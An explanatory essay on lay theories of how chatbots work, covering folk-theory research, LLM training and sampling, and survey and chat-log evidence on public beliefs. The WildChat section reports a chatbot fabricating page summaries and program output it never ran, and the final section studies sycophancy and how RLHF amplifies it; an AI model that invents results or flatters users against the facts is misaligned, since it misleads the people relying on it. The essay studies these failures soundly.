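# Lay theories of why chatbots behave as they do, and how accurate they are

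## What is a lay theory, and how is a chatbot made?

A lay theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that guides how a person uses it. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot such as ChatGPT looks up its answers will blame a wrong answer on a bad source, while someone who believes that it flatters its customers will discount its praise. People can hold such theories without having studied the technology, and may never have put them into words. Anthropologists and researchers in human-computer interaction usually call these explanations folk theories, and have collected folk theories of motion, home heating and social media. Chatbots are a newer subject. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople explained where chatbots get their knowledge and what to expect from them, and found that these explanations shaped how people used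 chatbots.

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, defined both parts of the older term "folk theory". It is "folk" because a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from one another. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, lets people make predictions and guides what they do. Specialists, by contrast, learn their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. The difference is more between kinds of explanation than kinds of people, because the same researcher or policymaker can hold both informal and technical accounts, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

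A mental model is narrower than a lay theory. It is a person's picture of a system's parts and workings, used to predict what the system will do. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a mental model as a functional blueprint and a folk theory as something looser that includes guiding beliefs about the whole system. A user's mental model of a chatbot might be a search engine with a summariser attached, and their lay theory might add that the company built it that way to sell advertising. Lay theories are often fragments, and people tolerate contradictions between them. Psychologists who study how people take advice from machines also use "theory of machine" to mean beliefs about what an intelligent system can do and how it will behave. Such beliefs can shape behaviour without being accurate, as In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs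 about conversational AI* notes.

### A wrong theory that works

Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy use, then held eight more interviews, with 12 people, that focused on heating and thermostats. He found two theories of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, a thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room has warmed up, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. According to the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a car's accelerator, so turning it further produces more heat. Heating engineers accept the feedback theory as a simplification but consider the valve theory wrong. Anyone who opens the casing can see that it contains only a switch.

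Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of his 12 interviewees gave the theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents thought that a cold house would warm up faster with the dial turned all the way up. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, the share who would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the interviewers had asked them beforehand.

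He then compared how well the two theories worked for the people who held them, and the valve theory did far better than an engineer would expect. Its holders turn the dial up in cold weather. The feedback theory gives no reason to do this, but it makes sense in many houses, where the outlying rooms get colder when it is cold outside. Its holders also believe, correctly, that a lower setting burns less fuel, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband understood correctly that the thermostat works by feedback, but he wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to make up the difference later. However, people who hold the valve theory tend to adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

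Kempton worked much of this out from the physics of houses and did not measure anyone's comfort or heating bills. He had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses, and in one of them somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, as a valve theorist might. But he had no interviews from those houses, and he granted that a household argument over the temperature could produce the same pattern. The main point holds despite these gaps. A theory can get the mechanism wrong and still lead people to do the right thing. DeVito and colleagues likewise treat a folk theory as good enough if it helps its holder reach a goal.

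Theories that work are also hard to dislodge. Bill, the man who gave Kempton the fullest version of the valve theory, worked out part of the feedback theory during his interview. Seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

### Wrong causes in the Facebook feed

Unlike a thermostat, which has one dial, the Facebook News Feed of the mid-2010s selected posts using close to 100,000 factors, and Facebook told its users little about them. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Of these, 62.5% did not know that an algorithm was hiding posts and thought that every post from every friend reached their feed.

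They still had to explain the posts they missed. Some blamed themselves for scrolling too fast. Seven assumed that certain friends did not post, and some took the silence to mean that a friend had chosen not to share things with them. The researchers had built a tool, FeedVis, that showed everything a person's friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed. Several participants then learned that Facebook had probably removed the posts, and that the friendship was not the problem. Their theory had fit what they saw on the screen, but it was wrong about the cause.

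Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some switched to the chronological feed, and some became choosier about clicking "like" because they now expected it to affect what they saw. This is weak evidence about the theories people form unaided, because the changes were self-reported and researchers had taught these people about the algorithm. The participants who already knew about the algorithm provide better evidence. One had been deliberately ignoring certain people so that their posts would disappear.

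A later paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), drew ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. Quartz listed them in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. They include the ideas that the feed favours people you interact with, that popular posts spread further, and that the selection is random. A theory can explain the feed to someone's satisfaction without giving them a way to act on it. When the researchers asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories, and eight people could think of no way to do it.

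### How well people think they understand

Bill had a detailed theory of thermostats but called himself ignorant about them. Most people instead overrate their own understanding. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. After learning to use a seven-point scale of understanding, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overrated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

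The cause is less certain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reviews several possible explanations, including that people attend to the visible parts of a device and neglect the hidden ones, or that they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. The paper's own experiments suggest that trying to explain a device may lower people's confidence in general more than it reveals gaps in what they know about that device, though the usual account is that it reveals such gaps. In the first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't tried to explain. Because people may give lower ratings the second time anyway, two further preregistered experiments added a comparison group that only copied out a text. Explaining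 one thing again lowered people's ratings of unrelated things.

In ordinary language, knowing "how something works" can mean knowing how to use it or knowing its mechanism, so the two are easily confused. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The same confusion is easy with chatbots, because anyone can use one within a minute without seeing any of the mechanism. Explanations may not correct it. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who were given explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. When survey respondents say they understand how chatbots work, their answers therefore measure their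 confidence and perhaps their skill as users. To learn what they believe about the mechanism, a researcher has to ask them to explain it.

### From a tenant's question to a reply

A language model is a trained network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. A chatbot is a product built around one. To follow the steps from model to chatbot, suppose a tenant types, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a scuffed wall. Can he do that?"

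Making a chatbot begins with pretraining, long before the tenant types anything. A company feeds the network an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network receives the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text is "ordinary wear and" and the next word is "tear", a network that gave "tear" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

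Lin describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context rather than a table of stored answers. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous or boilerplate ones, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. At this stage the network is a poor assistant. It might follow the tenant's question with a second question from another unhappy tenant, as often happens on web forums.

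Developers then fine-tune the network to behave like an assistant. They train it further on chosen pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it now tends to answer a question about a deposit. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, the developers turn these preferences into a reward signal, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. If raters like a clear verdict, a sympathetic opening and a suggestion to check the lease, the tenant will tend to get an answer with all three.

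This later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though many people picture it as a filter added to a neutral core. A product can also have filters, which are separate software. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloaded model, which runs without those filters, also tends to refuse such questions or repeat the party line. Outside groups have retrained it to answer them while keeping most of its ability to reason.

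Once training ends, the company freezes the weights and puts the model into a product. The model now works from its context, which is all the text it receives when it writes a reply. The context starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the tenant usually never sees. It might include the tone to use, today's date or an instruction to recommend professional advice on legal matters. If the product has saved memory, it may add a note, for example that the tenant lives in Ohio. The earlier messages in the conversation follow, and the question about the wall comes last.

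The model uses all this to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, a step called sampling. Suppose the reply so far reads "A landlord cannot charge you for normal", and the model assigns "wear" a probability of 0.6, "use" 0.3 and "damage" 0.1 (invented figures that ignore all other tokens). Software that always picks the most likely token will write "wear" every time. Most products allow some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "wear" rises to 78% and that of "damage" drops to 2%. At a temperature of 2, "wear" falls to 47% and "damage" rises to 19%. The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one. An unlucky early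 choice can therefore affect the rest of the answer, and the same question can get different answers on different days.

Deposit rules vary from place to place, so a good reply may need a search. To search, the model writes a search request instead of ordinary text. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the search and pastes the results into the context, and the model continues from there. If no search runs, the reply relies on what the weights hold about deposits, but it may read just as smoothly. The same loop lets a model use a calculator, query a database or operate other programs. Newer "reasoning" models write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) stresses that their architecture is unchanged and that they still predict one token after another.

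The tenant might then ask the chatbot why it gave that answer. According to the same paper, the chatbot produces its reply through another round of next-token prediction, giving reasons that would make the answer sensible rather than tracing what happened inside the network. The paper defends this on the grounds that people usually want such reasons when they ask "why", which may well be true of the tenant. But the chatbot's own account is poor evidence for a user trying to work out how chatbots function.

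### Lin's four distinctions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, uses this picture to sort true beliefs about chatbots from false ones. Lin says a belief usually starts from something true. It becomes a misconception when people blur one of four distinctions and so draw a wrong inference.

"It's just autocomplete" fairly describes what pretraining optimises, but it is a poor description of a deployed product that has also been fine-tuned and can run searches. In one comparison that Lin cites, adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by between a third and a half, without any change to the model itself.

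Another distinction is between the learned distribution and a single sample. The model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and the tenant sees one of them. Much of the blandness of chatbots comes from cautious settings, standard system prompts and the preferences used in fine-tuning, though people who call chatbots "the average of the internet" assume it is mathematically necessary. It is also a mistake to judge a chatbot by a screenshot, because one absurd answer shows that the system can produce it but not how often it does.

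Lin also distinguishes three places where a chatbot can hold information. The weights store information from the training text in a compressed form that loses some of the detail, and they don't change while people use the product. The context holds the current conversation, up to a limit. Storage outside the model includes saved notes, uploaded documents and the company's logs, and the product can feed parts of it back into the context. "It remembers me" and "it remembers nothing" can both be true of the same chatbot if the speakers mean different places.

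The last distinction is between competence and agency. A chatbot can explain deposit law well without wanting the tenant to win. People who hear a sympathetic and fluent answer may infer beliefs and feelings behind it. Others reason that a mere text predictor has no feelings, so it cannot be any good at law. Lin treats both inferences as the same error, and recommends asking which tasks the system performs reliably and what kind of agency the speaker is assuming.

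The paper is conceptual and presents no original data. Lin does not measure how common these beliefs are, so a misconception on the list might be widespread or held mainly by newspaper columnists. The treatment of agency is also less settled than the rest. Lin states without qualification that current systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but then concludes that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or possess agency. The distinctions about training, sampling and memory do not depend on the answer.

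### Three tests of accuracy

Calling a lay theory "accurate" can mean three different things, and a theory may do well on one count and badly on another.

An engineer would ask whether the theory describes the mechanism, and the valve theory does not. Lay theories of chatbots can be checked against the sequence of training and deployment described above. But when a company keeps its weights private, outsiders often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, so some beliefs about a particular product cannot be firmly judged.

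Users have more reason to ask whether the theory predicts behaviour. The valve theory predicts it rather well. A tenant who thinks of the chatbot as a well-read acquaintance with no law degree is entirely wrong about the mechanism, but will correctly expect sensible general advice and occasional confident mistakes. Users can check a prediction without access to the model's weights, as long as they run enough trials to be sure that the result was not due to chance.

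A lay theory can predict a chatbot's behavior correctly and still name the wrong cause. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the landlord is plainly a crook. The cause may be training, if the raters whose preferences shaped it liked answers that took the user's side. It may be product design, if the system prompt calls for a supportive tone. Or it may be a business motive, if the company wants customers to leave happy and come back. These explanations can all be true together, since a motive may lie behind the choice of what to reward. Each would also lead to much the same reply, so a tenant who expects flattery and gets it still doesn't know which is right. Evidence about the cause has to come from comparing versions of a model that differ in one stage of training, changing only the system prompt, or consulting records of what the company was trying to achieve. The cause matters because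 the remedies differ. The Facebook users who blamed their friends had no reason to open the feed settings. A tenant can ask for a blunter tone, but cannot retrain the model or change how the company earns its money.

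## How do people think chatbots learn and answer?

Most Americans know what chatbots do, but most do not choose the standard explanation of how they do it. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay that analyses the public dataset, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% chose the answer that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the option that the essay counts as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer.

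People did somewhat better when asked how chatbots learn to write. 39% said chatbots read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates, frequent users and members of Generation Z were more likely to say that chatbots read text, while older people more often chose programmers' rules.

Regular users did no better on the question about how chatbots answer. Among them, 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, much the same as everyone else. Users were also no better at defining what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", with 49% choosing the right definition against 52% of non-users. The survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, and wider for subgroups, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. People can know that chatbots invent things without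 knowing the jargon for it, so the essay goes too far when it concludes from the hallucination question that half the public does not know that AI can make things up.

### Libraries, search engines and human minds

Searchlight's respondents chose from prewritten phrases, while laypeople in Li and colleagues' focus groups had to use their own words. They inferred what terms such as "machine learning" meant, compared chatbots with familiar objects, and drew conclusions from trying them.

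People in other countries hold beliefs similar to the database view. CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, one Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library" of information that humans have stored, and others thought that chatbots collect material from Google and YouTube. Interviewees in both countries lacked words for what happens between question and answer, so they used "thinking" and "reading". Some meant this only as shorthand, but others assumed that a chatbot had read and understood every page it linked to. CNTI deliberately gave no counts, so the interviews show what kinds of belief exist but not how common they are.

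People also combine beliefs that seem incompatible on a questionnaire. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) asked 568 American undergraduates 14 multiple-choice questions about chatbots in March and May 2024, and had them rate how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to group students with similar answers. One group, 28% of the sample, typically said that language models search a database for the code that best matches a problem, but also that models get multiplication wrong because they calculate step by step, as humans do, and make mistakes along the way. This group rated chatbots "very likely" to succeed at most of the tasks.

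The 28% figure is uncertain. One standard method suggested eight groups, which the researchers thought too many, and other indices favoured three. Not every member of a group gave its typical answers, either. And 44% of the sample studied computer science, so it did not represent undergraduates in general. The evidence linking knowledge to expectations is stronger. The researchers tested three chatbots on the same tasks and counted a student as overestimating if their rating was more than one point too high on a five-point scale. Each one-unit rise in the knowledge score was associated with about six percentage points less overestimation. This is a correlation, and it concerns the chatbots of early 2024, which often failed to produce five words with two a's in them.

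### Does a chatbot look up its answers?

The belief that a chatbot works like a database includes at least three claims: that it holds the information, that it fetches a stored answer, and that the answer is exact.

The claim that chatbots fetch their answers is wrong for a language model working alone. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) illustrates this with the question of how jellyfish reproduce. The model was trained on many descriptions of jellyfish, so the words "jellyfish reproduce by" make such a description the probable continuation, and the model does not search a biology database. If developers trained a model only on astrology, it would give answers that sound right to astrologers.

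The two theories imply different results when many people ask the same question. Suppose 100 users ask for the capital of Australia, no search runs, and each reply so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02 (invented figures). If the software samples from these probabilities unchanged, about 90 users will read Canberra and about eight will read Sydney in an equally fluent sentence, whereas a database would give all 100 the same answer.

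Suppose a user asks when a small town's library opened, and the model's training data contained almost nothing about the town. The model might spread its probability over dozens of years, with 1908 the most probable at 0.04. A database with no record of the library would return nothing, but the model's probabilities have to add up to one, so some token always comes next. The user may well get a confident "1908". Developers can prevent this by fine-tuning the model to make "I don't know" more probable than any of the years.

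Even next-word guessing, the answer 28% chose, is a simplification. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that a language model outputs a list of probabilities for possible next words, though people commonly take the output to be the next word itself.

The claim that the system holds the information is closer to the truth. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains activation patching, a technique that shows why. A researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves one of the network's internal states, a long list of numbers that belongs to one word at one layer. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the state at the same layer for the matching word with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state carried the information that changed the answer.

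A model holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in a form that researchers can find and move. It forms the answer over many layers of calculation rather than fetching it as a whole record. In an example from PatchLens, the state above the word "Tower" at the twentieth layer was closest to the word "France", with "Paris" only third.

People who use a chatbot with search every day have good reason to say that it looks things up, and they are right whenever a search runs. But this belief overstates how exact the answer is, because the model writes new text from the search results and can get them wrong. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with teaching cards, makes this point on a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The model cannot look anything up inside itself, but an outside browser can do it for the model, and the answer may not match the page the browser finds.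 The people CNTI interviewed mostly assumed that the two match, and few opened the links to check.

Whether the belief is right therefore depends on which product a person has in mind. In Rismanchian and colleagues' study, 44% of the students who used ChatGPT-3.5 thought it highly likely that the chatbot could name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl. It could not, because it had no internet access and its training data ended before the game. A chatbot with search could have looked up the winner.

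### What programmers asked a chatbot to do

Chat logs offer different evidence because they record requests that people made for their own purposes. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that would make sense only if the chatbot had an ability it lacked. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The chatbot could not open web pages, run code, make images or recall earlier conversations. They found possible misconceptions in 450 conversations about programming, a few of which count in more than one row of the table below.

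| What the user seemed to expect | Example | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading web pages | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 |
| Working as a calculator | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
| Running code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Producing images, sound or video | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 |
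| Recalling an earlier conversation | "do you remember our last convo?" | 8 |
| Acting on the user's own computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| Knowing the latest software versions | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" | 6 |
| Obeying a command to reset the chat | "clear" | 5 |

The researchers found these 450 among 754 conversations that two AI models had already flagged as possibly containing misconceptions, so the result does not mean that 60% of programmers misunderstand chatbots. They began with 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code. One model, told to flag even doubtful cases, picked out 1,712, and a second model cut these to 957. The researchers then reviewed all but four of these and dropped duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, which left 754.

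Dividing 450 by 11,429 gives about 4%, but this is not a prevalence rate either. The screening may have missed cases, and one person could have had many conversations. In an earlier random sample of 500 Python conversations, the team had marked 50 for misconceptions, using a longer list on which its members often disagreed. Most mistaken beliefs would not show up in a log anyway, because someone who thinks that ChatGPT consults a database would still type "How do I sort a list?" as other users do.

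The requests are also ambiguous evidence of what users believed. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and some pasted in whole homework assignments without considering which parts it could do. Others may have expected it to work like a different product they understood correctly. In 2023 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, and a person who had used it might reasonably expect the same from another chatbot running GPT-4.

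The chatbot's replies help to explain how such expectations survive. It said outright that it lacked an ability in about 25% of the conversations about web pages and 36% of those about running code. The researchers counted these corrections by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Often the chatbot answered as if it had the ability. Asked about a page of software documentation, it listed "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and then presented two combinations as its output. Both added up to 389, but each included a number that was not on the list.

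O'Brien and colleagues also tracked users roughly by their scrambled internet addresses. Of the 144 addresses from which someone asked the chatbot to read a web page, 26 had another such request in a different conversation. There were no repeat requests from the 62 addresses from which someone asked for an image or other non-text output. One likely reason is that users can see when a picture is missing, while an invented summary of a web page looks like a real one. People who wanted pictures may also have given up on the chatbot altogether.

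### Scripts, rules and typed-in answers

The theory that chatbots follow a prewritten script describes older chatbots fairly well. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) explains that programmers hard-coded them to produce text according to strict rules. A person who learned about chatbots from a bank's website in 2015 learned this theory, and it was true at the time. It is wrong for language models, which can answer questions that no scriptwriter foresaw and can word their answers differently each time. Some stock text is still used with language models, for instance when a filter replaces a reply with a standard refusal.

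The 23% who said that people typed in answers were partly right, because people do write model answers for one stage of a chatbot's training. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, lists this stage in its technical primer as fine-tuning on curated examples of good conversations. The chatbot learns from these answers rather than storing them to hand out later, so a worker who writes a good reply about a broken boiler also helps to make its replies about deposits more orderly. Most of what a chatbot can say about subjects such as jellyfish or Australia comes from pretraining, not from these written answers.

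No person writes an ordinary reply from a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The 6% who imagined a human writer were right that people are involved, but those people wrote examples and compared answers months before the user typed anything.

The 33% who chose programmers' rules were partly right. Companies do write rules about how a chatbot should behave. The same primer mentions instructions in the hidden system prompt, filters that block prohibited material, and Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system gives feedback on a model's answers according to written principles and developers train the model on that feedback. But nobody wrote rules for how a language model forms a sentence. The model learned grammar, along with the usual structure of a complaint letter, from the text it trained on.

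Most of these rules don't work like ordinary code, which would block a forbidden word every time. An instruction in a system prompt is more text in the context, and it only makes some replies more likely than others. A chatbot told never to give legal advice may therefore still give some to a tenant with a persuasive story, which would surprise someone who pictures the rules as ordinary code.

### "It's just autocomplete"

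People who correctly answer on a survey that chatbots guess the next word can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may infer that a chatbot can only produce plausible filler, like the suggestions above a phone's keyboard.

Lin traces some slogans of this sort to narrower arguments. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a long critique of large language models that also covered their scale, training data sources and the harms of synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with image compression. Both slogans described something real, but they became folk theories once people repeated them as full accounts of what these systems are.

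The inference fails because one can learn very little about what a system can do from a description of its output step. To give a high probability to the right next token after "The integral of x from 0 to 4 is", a network has to get the integral right somehow. The description also leaves out everything around the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query the databases of a US government biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genetics, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Every query GeneGPT sent was itself a string of predicted tokens. Lin's other examples include AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions to mathematical problems, a program scores them, and the best ones go into the next round. On 67 problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several.

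People who hold the autocomplete theory rightly expect chatbots to make fluent errors, unlike people who think chatbots look up answers in a database. But the theory leads its holders to underrate what chatbots can do, and it becomes a worse guide to chatbots' behaviour as companies add more training and tools. Someone who relies on it may not ask for help with a tax form that a chatbot could explain.

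### "A neutral core with a filter on top"

Another belief is that a chatbot still contains a neutral system that would answer anything, which the company covered with a layer of censorship and politeness after pretraining. This is partly true, since companies do put filters around their models, but fine-tuning is not one of those filters.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest counterexample, because people who download the model and run it without the app's filters still get refusals on political topics. Lin reports that when a prompt combines a harmless problem with a politically sensitive one, the model can stop its step-by-step reasoning as soon as it reaches the sensitive part. A filter that only checked the finished answer would not interrupt the reasoning.

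The training behind the censorship can be partly reversed, but only by changing the model itself. People who conclude that the censorship must be permanent are therefore also wrong. Some groups retrained R1, and others got similar results by finding the weights most closely tied to the refusals and editing or removing them.

The word "neutral" is the weakest part of the belief. A model fresh from pretraining already reflects the habits, gaps and opinions in the text its developers collected. Retraining R1 to answer questions about Tiananmen freely replaces one set of learned tendencies with another. Many people will think the new set is better, with good reason, but there was no neutral original for the retraining to restore.

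### What a multiple-choice question can reveal

The Searchlight figures are harder to interpret than they first seemed, partly because some respondents may have guessed. If everyone had chosen at random among the four options, each would have received about 25%, so the 28% for next-word prediction is barely better than chance. But only 6% chose the human writer, so the public was not choosing entirely at random. If guessers spread themselves evenly over all four options, they added at most 6 points to each, and at least 39% of respondents really favoured the database. If they ruled out the human writer and guessed evenly among the other three, they could have added up to 21 points to each, and as few as 24% of respondents may have really favoured the database. Either way, the database was the most popular theory, though the share who really believed it may be well below 45%.

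The wording of the options also matters. "Guessing" sounds careless, so a person who has had good answers from a chatbot may not want to describe it that way. Some products visibly look things up, and respondents can choose only one of the four options. Someone who has seen ChatGPT display a list of websites could sensibly choose the database option while knowing that the chatbot composes its own sentences.

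Lincroft and colleagues dealt with this complication in the wording of their questions. Two of their items begin with a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools". One is about how such a chatbot came to cite a court case that doesn't exist. The correct answer is that it predicted likely text, as it does when it says something true.

They asked 13 such questions of 61 people with no formal background in AI, after each had spent time with one of two interactive lessons on language models. The average score was 57% in one group and 67% in the other. Most of these people used generative AI several times a week, and all said they were at least moderately interested in how it works. The researchers gave no test beforehand, so the scores do not measure how much anyone learned. The difference between producing an answer and retrieving one was among the lower-scoring group's worst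 topics, which suggests that Searchlight's wording does not fully explain the confusion about lookup.

Even careful questions can have debatable answers. One option scored as wrong in the same test is that a chatbot without search applies "stored facts and rules it memorized during training". An expert might hesitate to call that wrong, given what activation patching shows about Paris and Rome. Answer keys can also become outdated. In 2024 Rismanchian and colleagues marked students wrong for saying that a language model multiplies step by step and may make a mistake along the way. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a mistake in one of those steps can make the answer wrong.

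In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults an open question about what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. Open questions avoid suggesting answers, but this one didn't ask how chatbots work, so the results don't contradict the 45% who chose the database. A person can think of ChatGPT first when they hear "AI" and still believe that it works like a search engine.

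A better test would ask people what they expect to happen, much as interviewers in the thermostat studies asked how far people would turn the dial. A pollster could ask whether two people who type the same question will get the same answer, word for word, or what a chatbot without search will do when asked about a book that doesn't exist. People who really believe that chatbots look up answers in a database should expect identical answers and a report that the book is missing, while those who chose the database option only because a chatbot once showed them a list of websites might expect neither.

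## Why do chatbots agree with their users?

Many users notice that chatbots agree with them and praise them more than the facts warrant. Researchers call this sycophancy, and users have several theories about why it happens. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected discussions of it from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched for 73 keywords and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, written by 54,014 people.

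Some forum members blamed RLHF, the stage of training that rewards the kind of answer people prefer. One wrote that raters give higher marks to answers that affirm their own views, so the model comes to favour agreement over objectivity. Others thought the chatbot had learned to flatter from its training text, because people flatter one another. Many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people using it. Some blamed users themselves, arguing that the chatbot reflects a person's tone and opinions, so people who bring it muddled arguments get uncritical agreement.

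The study can't show how common each theory is. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 0.05% of the discussion pointed to RLHF, which would be roughly 70 posts and comments. They got such percentages by counting words from prepared lists, which miss anyone who describes biased raters in unexpected terms. Their search keywords also included "letter", "press", "somewhat" and "conversation", which appear in many posts that have nothing to do with flattery. They gave no percentages for the business theory or the mirror theory, only "many users" and "some users".

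Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than other people, and those who post about ChatGPT's behavior have probably thought about it more than most. So their posts are better evidence of which explanations exist than of what the public believes.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The RLHF theory describes a real mechanism. Suppose a tenant writes, "I painted the bedroom black without asking. He can't charge me for that, can he?" One possible answer agrees with the tenant, and another says that the landlord probably can. From raters' choices between such answers, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. A widely used method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

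P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version of this goal, which is to maximise

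average reward − w × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed, and the weight w sets how heavily drifting is penalized. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/w) and rescales the results so they sum to one. With a weight of 0.1, the probability of the agreeing answer relative to the correcting one rises by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model agreed half the time, the odds of agreement rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the trained model agrees about 98% of the time.

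A mild majority among raters has become a near certainty in the chatbot. With a weight of 1, the same training would only have reproduced the raters' 60%. The result also depends on how often the starting model agreed:

| Starting model agrees | After training, w = 1 | After training, w = 0.5 | After training, w = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 14% | 20% | 87% |
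| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

The forum members who blamed the training text are partly right. Preference training changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give, and that model learned to give agreeable answers from text people wrote.

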